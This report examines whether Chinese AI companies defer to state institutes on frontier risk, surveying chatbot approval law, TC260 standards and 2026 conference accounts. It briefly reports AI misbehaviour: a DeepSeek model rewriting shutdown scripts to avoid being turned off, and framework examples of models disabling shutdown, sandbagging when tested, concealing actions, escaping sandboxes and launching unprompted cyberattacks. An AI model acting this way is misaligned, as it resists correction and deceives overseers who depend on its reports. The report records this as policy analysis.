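# Do Chinese AI companies defer to state institutes on frontier risk? The evidence

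## The companies, the institutes and what would count as deference

Frontier risk is the risk that the most capable AI models will lead to severe, large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or because humans lose control of them. In China, several research, testing and standards bodies that the state funds or runs ("state institutes" below) work on this risk. They test models for dangerous abilities, publish frameworks for managing them and collect pledges from industry. But companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build the country's strongest models, and they decide which safeguards to add and whether to publish a model for anyone to download.

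Chinese companies have good reason to stay on good terms with the state, but most of the institutes cannot license a product, fine a company or demand to see a model. Those powers belong to regulators, chiefly the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) ranks the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found little public evidence that even the most technically able institute can require access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval.

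According to the same account, Chinese authorities still use "safety" to mean mainly information security and content control, and the leading developers generally treat it as a matter of compliance. A company can therefore have a full record of cooperation with the state on AI safety while having done very little about frontier risk.

### The developers

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems that they release with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the trained model. Eight companies matter most for the question here:

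- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, publishes its models' weights; DeepSeek describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence. It is now partly state-owned, Graylin and colleagues report.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and keeps some of them closed.
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is a start-up that makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot AI, another start-up, makes the Kimi models and released Kimi K3 shortly before the July 2026 conference.
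- MiniMax is a start-up whose stock-market filings, like Z.ai's, give outsiders some view of how it talks about safety, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* pointed out.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- Baidu, the search company, makes the Ernie models.

### The institutes

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most engineering capacity of the institutes. It trains its own large models, the InternLM family, and runs OpenCompass, which scores models on hundreds of benchmarks. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits it with much of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities. With Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, it wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the "Shanghai framework"), first published in July 2025. Graylin and colleagues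 describe the laboratory as a model developer, a government-supported research body, a commercial operation and a potential evaluator of rivals' models, so in a sense it competes with the companies it might advise. A company might therefore hesitate to give it an unreleased model, however good its testers are.

Two Beijing bodies have similar names but do different work. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a nonprofit founded in 2018, trains talent, brings the field together and was among the first in China to build large language models. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, often talks about the dangers of advanced AI, but Logogram notes that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, has a narrower scope that is closer to frontier risk. It works roughly as an AI safety institute for the city, and Zeng's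 group has developed ForesightSafety Bench, an initiative that covers autonomous behaviour and catastrophic risks.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under MIIT, is the institute that companies are most likely to deal with. It invites them to register their products for safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the latest round. CAICT recruits companies through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body with 1,439 member organisations according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

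The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions. It presented itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origin to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first two such institutes. Several well-connected Chinese experts wanted one too, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy adviser Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it should cover. Rumours of a national institute spread over the following months, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to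 be bidding for the role. Forming a network meant the government did not have to choose between them. It also gave China a body to represent it abroad. China was not part of the international network of safety institutes when that network began, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists the association's founding members as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Peking University, Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT body. None of the eight companies above is on that list. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at the association, whereas the British institute had started with about £50 million a year and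 over 100 people. The association's phone number and address were Tsinghua's. Its tie to the government was unclear, though AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, has publicly confirmed official backing.

Even CnAISDA's diplomatic role may be shrinking. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a planned world AI organisation would replace it as China's main body for international engagement, and 29 countries signed that organisation's founding agreement in July 2026. An undated notice from Tsinghua University says CnAISDA will continue research on frontier safety evaluation. However, the association has no testers of its own, so it has no findings a company could defer to, although its members do.

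### Two cases that do not fit neatly

CAICT does not license or punish companies, so it counts as an institute here. But it works for MIIT, which does have power over companies, and a manager may well read a request from CAICT as a request from the ministry. If the company then complies, it may be deferring to CAICT's expertise or keeping on good terms with MIIT, and outsiders cannot tell which. Evidence about CAICT therefore needs more caution than evidence about the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose advice carries less official weight.

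SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile of Concordia AI's founder, describes the organisation as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It is not a state body, but it co-wrote the Shanghai framework with a state laboratory. A company that changes its plans because of the framework is therefore at least partly following a state institute's work. If a company acts on a test that Concordia AI ran by itself, it is following a private adviser, which does not count as deference to a state institute even if the test covers the same dangers.

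### What deference means, and how much each kind of evidence can show

A company defers to a state institute, as the term is used here, when it changes or limits what it does because of the institute's findings or advice, and no law required the change. The causal link is the difficult part, because a company that would have added the same safeguard anyway has agreed with the institute, which is good but isn't deference.

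The evidence comes in grades, from weak to strong:

1. Contact. Company staff and institute staff attend the same events or talk. Graylin and colleagues saw major developers alongside the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and researchers associated with the Beijing institute in workshops at the 2026 conference. Contact gives advice a route and shows nothing about its reception.
2. Use of an institute's work. A company runs its model on an institute's benchmark or borrows its list of risks. Engineers pick up useful tools wherever they find them. The Shanghai laboratory itself ran tests with Inspect, the British institute's software, and nobody would conclude that it takes direction from London.
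3. Participation. The company registers for a test, signs a pledge or joins a programme. This costs some time and a little exposure, but the company may carry on exactly as before.
4. Acknowledgement in writing. The company names an institute's work in a document of its own. DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 refers to red-line categories from the second version of the Shanghai framework, as *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported.
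5. A decision changed on an institute's advice. The company delays a release, withholds weights or adds a safeguard, and something ties that choice to what the institute said.

Only the fifth grade is full deference. The grades do not have to occur in order. A company could drop a planned release after one private phone call and leave no evidence of the first four.

DigiTimes, relaying a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources, wrote that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but gave no details of its scope or timing. If companies keep such work private, the public record will understate whatever deference there is. That is a reason to be cautious about concluding that companies do not defer to state institutes, though hardly a reason to presume that they do.

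### Other reasons a company might act

Four other explanations could produce the same behaviour as deference, and each later piece of evidence has to be checked against them.

Legal compulsion is common. Anyone launching a public AI product in China has to get onto a government safety list. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* put the number of approved companies at more than 6,000, and a small industry of vendors offers to handle the paperwork. A test taken to get onto the list is content compliance. In a greyer case, a company adopts an institute's advice early because it expects the advice to become a rule. This is closer to compulsion than to deference. The expectation has some basis, since Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety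 in China #26*, and TC260 sits under CAC.

Foreign law and foreign customers increasingly influence Chinese developers. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little inside China and that a growing share of the developers' revenue comes from abroad. Customers there have their own requirements. Maxwell (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the Trump administration was weighing new disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models. DeepSeek's vocabulary may also reflect foreign influence. It titled its December policy a "systemic risk" policy, using the European Union's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

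Chinese companies may also copy American laboratories, sometimes after an institute has pointed them to American policies. After 17 companies signed the AIIA's safety commitments in December 2024, CAICT asked them how they were carrying these out and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Concordia AI reported. A signatory that then wrote a similar policy might have been responding to CAICT or copying OpenAI, and was probably doing some of both. CAICT's own influence is clearest when a company follows its advice even where that advice departs from American practice.

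Publicity is another possible motive, because a good test result or a published policy can reassure investors, customers and officials at little cost. According to DigiTimes, Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, told reporters that American companies publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising, while experts said that Chinese firms stay discreet for fear of damaging market confidence. That may be changing, since Z.ai and MiniMax now have stock-market investors too. Publicity is a poor explanation for steps that cost the company money or that it never announces.

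An invented example shows how hard these are to tell apart. A start-up called Northbank registers its new agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, for a CAICT test. CAICT finds that the agent obeys malicious instructions in three cases out of ten. If Northbank ships on schedule and advertises its scores in other categories, it has only participated. If it waits a month and adds a filter, that could be deference, but it may have acted because a German customer had put the same filter into a draft contract, or because CAC would have refused the product without it. Companies rarely publish the documents an outsider would want to see to settle the matter. These would be a dated plan to ship without the filter, then CAICT's finding, then a new plan that gives the finding as its reason, with no new demand from anyone else in between.

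### What the main sources have at stake

Concordia AI needs the most care as a source, because much of the English-language record comes from its newsletter and it is also a participant. When it reports that companies or standards bodies are taking up ideas from the Shanghai framework, it is reporting the success of its own work. It also offers consulting on AI safety, and DeepSeek commissioned and paid for its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, a week before the policy that refers to the framework. Under the stated terms, the fee was agreed in advance and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. The fee does not seem to have kept Concordia AI from publishing unflattering results, including that the model, with its guardrails off, rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant tests to avoid being turned off. Concordia AI's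 reports are a good source for who signed what and when, but a weaker one for how much it mattered.

Other sources overlap or have a slant. The AI Frontiers article is by Singer, Elmgren and Guest and draws largely on their Carnegie paper, so where the two agree they count as one source. Graylin and colleagues rely heavily on unnamed contacts, several of whom argued that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for safety testing. That may be true, but a laboratory short of chips would have an interest in saying so either way. *Red Lines* sets out to show that Chinese AI threatens American national security, a case that is stronger if Chinese developers are capable and careless.

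## What the law requires, and what powers the institutes have

Chinese law requires companies to test public chatbots before launch, and nearly all of that testing concerns what the chatbots say. Only actions beyond a company's legal duties can count as deference, and the law imposes few duties on frontier risk.

### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must uphold "core socialist values" and keep its service from producing forbidden material, such as calls to overthrow the state. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as nearly every general chatbot could, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with CAC.

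The Measures give little detail on the assessment. TC260 supplied it in February 2024 with a technical document known as TC260-003. Suppose that Northbank, the invented start-up from the earlier example, wants to launch a chatbot. Under TC260-003 and the Measures it would go through roughly these steps:

1. Northbank samples each source of training data and drops any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.
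2. It builds a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It also writes two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. The chatbot should refuse everything in one of them and should answer everything in the other, which includes innocuous questions about Chinese politics, history and culture.
3. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. It then draws at least 300 from each of the smaller banks. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of the others.
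4. It writes up the results. Northbank may do the whole assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it does the work itself, three responsible people sign the report, including the company's legal representative.
5. It files the report with the CAC office in its province, which reviews the application and passes it up to the national office. The keyword lists and test questions go in with it. Northbank cannot lawfully open the chatbot to the public until the filing goes through.
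6. It keeps the keyword list and question banks up to date, and repeats the assessment after any major change to the model.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since replaced TC260-003. China's standards administration released the final text in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) found that the standard kept most of the core provisions of the 2024 public draft, including detailed numerical benchmarks. A service that works in several languages must now pass in all of them, and models that run on a user's own device must meet equivalent moderation standards. Two companion standards cover training data and the human labelling of examples.

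The standard is formally a recommendation, but Concordia AI describes it as a de facto requirement because providers have to submit the documents it calls for when they register. A company that meets the standard is therefore complying with CAC, even though a standards committee wrote the text.

### What the 31 risks cover

TC260-003 sorts the risks into five categories, and the final standard has the same five and the same total.

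| Category | Risks | Examples | Nearest approach to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or secession; promoting terrorism; obscenity; harmful falsehoods | Promotion of terrorism and violence |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health | None |
| Commercial misconduct | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; leaking trade secrets | None |
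| Infringement of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, use of a person's likeness, physical and mental health | Harm to health, read broadly |
| Failures in sensitive fields | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers, for instance in medicine or critical infrastructure | Unreliability in critical infrastructure |

The first two categories, with 17 of the 31 risks, are about content, such as whether an answer promotes terrorism. Most of the rest concern ordinary legal wrongs that a chatbot might commit through its answers. None of the 31 is a frontier risk in the sense used here, such as a model helping an untrained person make a working nerve agent, or an AI agent breaking into a company's network by itself.

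Content control and the prevention of catastrophic risk overlap to some extent in practice. A question about making explosives could easily go in the bank of questions to refuse, and a model trained to refuse it is slightly harder to misuse. However, the pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 sampled, which suits content control much better than catastrophic risk. That failure rate may be tolerable for clumsy remarks about someone's age, particularly if filters catch many of them after launch, but it would be terrible for instructions on culturing a pathogen.

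Concordia AI reports that an early technical document behind the standard referred to deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. That reference does not appear in the draft national standard or the final version. It isn't clear why. The committee may have thought these frontier risks too remote, or it may have been reluctant to add a clause to a testable standard without an agreed test. A company can comply fully with GB/T 45654-2025 without testing for any of these risks.

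Enforcement has followed the same priorities. It intensified in 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules.

### What the process leaves out

The Interim Measures do not apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. A company may train a system with dangerous abilities and use it internally for months without filing it with CAC. It may also publish the weights. In an article in *Science*, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts described the rules as friendly to innovation because they focus on service providers and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, which summarised the article, the group included Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the two best-known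 expert drafts of an AI Law, and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

This exemption matters a great deal for frontier risk because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the refusals that the chatbot needed to pass. DeepSeek has to file before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, but the filing system does not give CAC the same control over the weights. The *Science* paper noted the possibility of "extreme risks" from misuse of open models, suggested more caution with frontier models and urged Chinese developers to be more transparent about their safety measures. The new requirements for on-device models might cover some open models that customers run on their own machines, but Concordia AI thought it unclear how anyone could enforce them.

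The Interim Measures also do not require providers to red-team their models regularly, that is, to have testers attack them repeatedly in search of dangerous behaviour. Under TC260-003, providers are to monitor and evaluate their services routinely and fix the problems they find, but they can choose the method. In a May 2025 essay, Zhang and He Jiaxin proposed that a future law exempt open-source developers from liability if they publish risk assessments, add safeguards against misuse and patch weaknesses that users report. Concordia AI warned that some of the proposed conditions, such as monitoring how people use a downloaded model, might be impossible to carry out.

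China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article under which the state will improve AI risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. Concordia AI concluded that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers. A separate AI Law has been under discussion for years, but the State Council's 2025 legislative plan no longer listed a draft for submission.

### Whether an institute can demand a model or block it

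CAC can block a chatbot by refusing its filing. Under the Interim Measures, the authorities can also inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. They can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a study of the agencies likely to matter in US-China talks, calls CAC's filing and registration system the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI. CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why clearance focuses on content.

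No institute is known to have comparable powers. Paul Triolo, a contributor to the 2026 conference account by Graylin and colleagues, made the earlier finding that there is little public evidence of them even at the most technically able institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He was writing about its access to models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Baidu. The lack of public evidence counts fairly strongly against formal powers, because a general right to demand models from private companies would normally need a published rule, and someone would have noticed it. An informal understanding between the laboratory and a regulator would be much easier to miss.

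The other institutes look no stronger. Asia Society concludes that Beijing still lacks a "clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator" and describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the bodies that know most about testing models have little power and those that could act lack the specialists. This agrees with Triolo's finding but does not independently confirm it, since the study comes from the same research centre as the conference account and draws on Triolo's earlier writing.

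An institute could still take part in the compulsory process in two ways. First, a company could hire it, since TC260-003 lets companies pay a third party to do their security assessments. The company would then choose its own assessor, and the assessment would still be about the 31 risks. Second, CAC could ask it for help. The Interim Measures require institutions and staff that take part in assessments and inspections to keep information confidential, so the drafters evidently expected CAC to use outside help. According to Asia Society, CAC works with technical bodies such as CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team. If CAC sent the Shanghai laboratory to examine a model, the company would have to cooperate, and an outsider who didn't know about CAC's role could easily mistake this for deference to the laboratory.

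The institutes may influence companies even though they lack formal power. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also cannot license or block a model, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages, but does not require, American developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release. Asia Society reports that CnAISDA appears to have good relations with the leading Chinese developers, but there is no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI's do.

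### Two accounts from the 2026 conference

Written rules don't show how officials and companies understand their duties. The best recent evidence comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where two contributors to the account by Graylin and colleagues formed rather different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo are both honorary fellows at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

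Graylin's private conversations are the basis for the earlier points that officials use "safety" to mean mainly control of information and that developers treat it as compliance. The contacts indicated that misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons received comparatively little attention. Loss of control was mostly not a priority for developers, although some safety institutions were taking more interest in it. Developers already found the constraints on them burdensome. Graylin concluded that proposals for cooperation built around loss of control were unlikely to make much progress, and that joint work against criminals and terrorists had better prospects.

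Triolo paid more attention to the institutes and was more impressed. He saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year's conference and a network of specialised bodies beginning to mature. Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, presented a scheme for testing models throughout their development, covering general capabilities, safety, agent behaviour and tool use. Triolo also saw a division of labour in which Shanghai was building the testing systems, while groups in Beijing, at Tsinghua University and around Zeng Yi, were working out which risks to test for and how to fit them into national and international rules.

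The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was describing regulators and companies, and Triolo mostly institutes. The institutes could become much better at testing while the companies continue to do little more than CAC requires. Triolo himself says that the remaining challenge is institutional, and in a single essay he both praises the Shanghai laboratory's testing and finds that the laboratory lacks authority.

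Both accounts are weak evidence. Graylin uses only words like "several" and "multiple" to count the unnamed contacts, so the claim about developers could rest on three conversations or on thirty. People at a Chinese company may also be guarded with an American visitor. Triolo's sources are easier to identify, since much of his case rests on a public presentation and on who appeared at which events. But a laboratory director speaking at a conference will naturally present the most ambitious version of the work. Triolo also spoke in favour of independent evaluation on a panel at the same conference, so he may have been inclined to expect it.

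Heads of laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their weights. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models and had already met major technology companies about restricting foreign access. Graylin offered three explanations: the laboratories had not yet been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights. The draft controls issued in October fit the third explanation best. Graylin's contacts may therefore have been right, but their accounts were a poor guide to what the ministries were preparing.

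Graylin's account of the companies still seems the more reliable of the two, mainly because the written rules support it. Two other writers read those rules as he does. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the same account, describes the Interim Measures as focused on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material, and adds that the State Council told regulators to avoid deterring good-faith innovation. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) likewise describes Chinese AI regulation as strict but aimed at protecting the Communist Party's control of information. Uren is a cybersecurity commentator and cites no interviews for this claim, so it is informed opinion more than new evidence.

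Graylin's account of the regulators may already be out of date. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was flagging loss-of-control risks and risks at the intersection of AI and biology, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The regulator's concern would not by itself change what a company has to test.

### The rules of autumn 2026

As far as public coverage shows, no rule from autumn 2026 gives an institute a formal role in testing for frontier risk. TC260 published a third version of its voluntary safety framework in September. The legally binding measure is a set of export controls.

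On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, counted 14 additions to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, with 23 of the 40 related to AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. It would also ban exports of agents built for national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

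The restricted list matters more for the companies discussed here. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ministries could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size, though the draft does not name them.

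The commerce ministry's stated reasons are closer to frontier risk than any of the 31 risks in the content standard. The ministry cited preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry also mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software autonomously, which could threaten critical infrastructure.

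But the controls limit technology transfer, and as a safety measure they leave large gaps. AsiaOne reports that foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. That access is enough for a criminal who wants help with malware. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release, which presumably includes the published weights of Kimi K3. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Concordia AI wrote in the heading of its briefing that the draft was "not the end of open weight".

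Coverage of the draft mentions ministries but no testing institute. A company can report a parameter count itself, so that criterion hardly requires an institute. But somebody has to measure "world-leading capabilities" before an official can decide whether a licence is necessary. The Shanghai laboratory would be an obvious choice because it already runs a large benchmarking service. This is a guess, and the ministries could just as well rely on a company's own figures or on published rankings.

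Exporters had to register certain overseas technology transfers from 16 October, although the public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which relayed the announcement, describes no safety test. Six days would have been a short time for a serious evaluation of dangerous abilities, unless the companies had started well before.

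Two other plans, neither of them law by October, might give an institute more of a role. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a benchmark to evaluate AI models for problems including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false answers presented as fact. Those are everyday faults, but a state benchmark could later cover more severe ones. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the Jamestown Foundation says that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", with different rules for open models depending on their risk. Officials would then need someone to decide which tier a new model belongs in before its developer publishes the weights.

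## Whether institute research shapes national standards

State institutes that cannot require companies to hand over a model might still influence them through national standards. If an institute persuaded TC260 to include a test for dangerous abilities in a standard, and CAC then expected companies to pass it, every large developer would have to run the test. Companies would be complying with CAC rather than deferring to the institute, but the institute would have influenced what they test for. So far, the institutes have gained good positions inside TC260, but frontier risk appears mostly in documents that companies are free to ignore.

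### How TC260 writes its documents

TC260 relies on other organisations for much of its drafting. It brought together specialist bodies, research institutes and companies under CAC's guidance for the latest version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The notice names only two of them, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre, both part of CAC. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, organised the work on the 2025 version.

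A working group discusses proposals for national standards, a team from institutes and companies writes the text, TC260 publishes a draft for comment, and the standards administration issues the final version. TC260's secretariat also publishes practice guides, which are advisory.

TC260 used to handle AI mainly through a special working group on emerging technologies, which also covered quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a separate AI safety working group, known as WG9. Concordia AI lists a chair and four vice-chairs:

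- Zhou Bowen, the chair, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Wei Kai, from CAICT
- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT
- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

Zhou and Wei come from institutes that have written tests for frontier risks. The other three come from bodies that usually work on cybersecurity and policing.

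More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's second plenary meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI, co-author of the Shanghai framework, has also joined the group. Ordinary members of such a large group probably have little influence. The chair should have more, although CAC guides TC260's work and could presumably block Zhou's proposals.

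### Three versions of the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is TC260's broadest statement on the dangers of AI. TC260 has published a version during national cybersecurity week every September since 2024. Version 1.0 sorted risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0 added a third class, indirect effects on society, and version 3.0 keeps all three. Geopolitechs compared version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, because version 2.0 added more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life.

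The treatment of loss of control has changed most. Version 1.0 mentioned an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness and escapes human control. Version 2.0 still listed self-awareness and added practical measures such as kill switches. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) emphasises what models have reportedly done, and warns of models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their true abilities or refuse instructions. It lists these behaviours alongside hallucination, as faults of the model itself.

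A box in version 3.0 gives three examples. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script when told to shut down, and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and hacked into real outside systems to improve their scores. A later passage covers agents that start a cyberattack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. The preface describes signs that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and includes a call for vigilance about whether humans will still be able to foresee and control where it goes.

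These are frontier risks. But the same document calls promoting innovation the first priority. On catastrophic risk, its opening principles commit China only to studying what norms countries might agree on.

TC260 warned in version 1.0 that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and version 2.0 again listed the spread of such knowledge. Chinese officials have said little in public about how serious they think the danger is. On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 came out, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assesses the risk that people will use AI to make biological weapons. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) gives the full reply. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated general phrases from a speech by Xi Jinping and mentioned that version 3.0 had updated the classification of risks, but did not assess the biological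 danger. According to issue 24 of Concordia AI's AI Safety in China, an official white paper on arms control in late 2025 flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but not the other weapons that AI might help someone build.

Version 2.0 introduced the concern about open weights, after small open models had made AI much easier to obtain. The Carnegie Endowment found that this version raised concerns about the misuse of open models but offered only a weak countermeasure. Version 3.0 describes more exactly how people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and how the developer cannot send a repair to every copy. The same paragraph criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. A developer looking for official advice on whether to publish its weights would therefore find arguments for both choices.

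None of the three versions is binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Carnegie similarly thought version 2.0 might preview later technical standards and possibly regulations.

Version 3.0 could eventually give the institutes a role. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. An institute such as CAICT or a commercial testing firm could do the verification, but the framework is voluntary, so companies wouldn't have to use either.

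### What the working group is working on

At the working group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also suggested that countries explore ways to recognise one another's test results. On 4 April TC260 published its priorities for the year:

1. Classifying and grading the security of AI applications
2. Assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
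3. The security of human-like services, such as AI companions
4. Agent safety
5. Safety guardrails
6. Data security and personal information

The list does not mention frontier risk by name, though the work on agents and guardrails could cover some of it. The clearest indication of what TC260 means by agent safety is a 90-page report it published that spring. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the report identifies 11 threats and deals mostly with near-term problems, such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission. But it includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for humans to intervene, which would also help against loss of control. TC260 proposed eight new standards in the report and wants six of them within one to two years.

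The attention to agents is largely due to OpenClaw, an agent program that spread very quickly in China in early 2026. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning about it on 5 February. CNCERT followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely. TC260 then drafted a practice guide on installing, running and removing it. The working group started work just as several government bodies were worrying about OpenClaw, so it is not surprising that agents were a priority.

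TC260 published the April list four days after the group first met and must have prepared most of it before then, so the list can't fairly be read as a rejection of Zhou's appeal. A better test will be the group's revision of the AI Safety Standards System, TC260's January 2025 blueprint for the standards it plans to write. The blueprint was meant to put version 1.0 of the framework into practice, and by spring 2026 TC260 had not updated it for version 2.0. The working group's mandate includes proposing such a system. If the next blueprint includes a standard for testing models for deception or for help with biological weapons, Zhou's appeal will have had some effect.

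TC260 tends to mention frontier risks in general statements and then leave them out of its standards and guidance for companies. The final chatbot standard, GB/T 45654-2025, left out the frontier risks that an early technical document had mentioned. In September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the framework came out, TC260 published a guide on responding to AI emergencies, which has little on frontier risks, according to Concordia AI.

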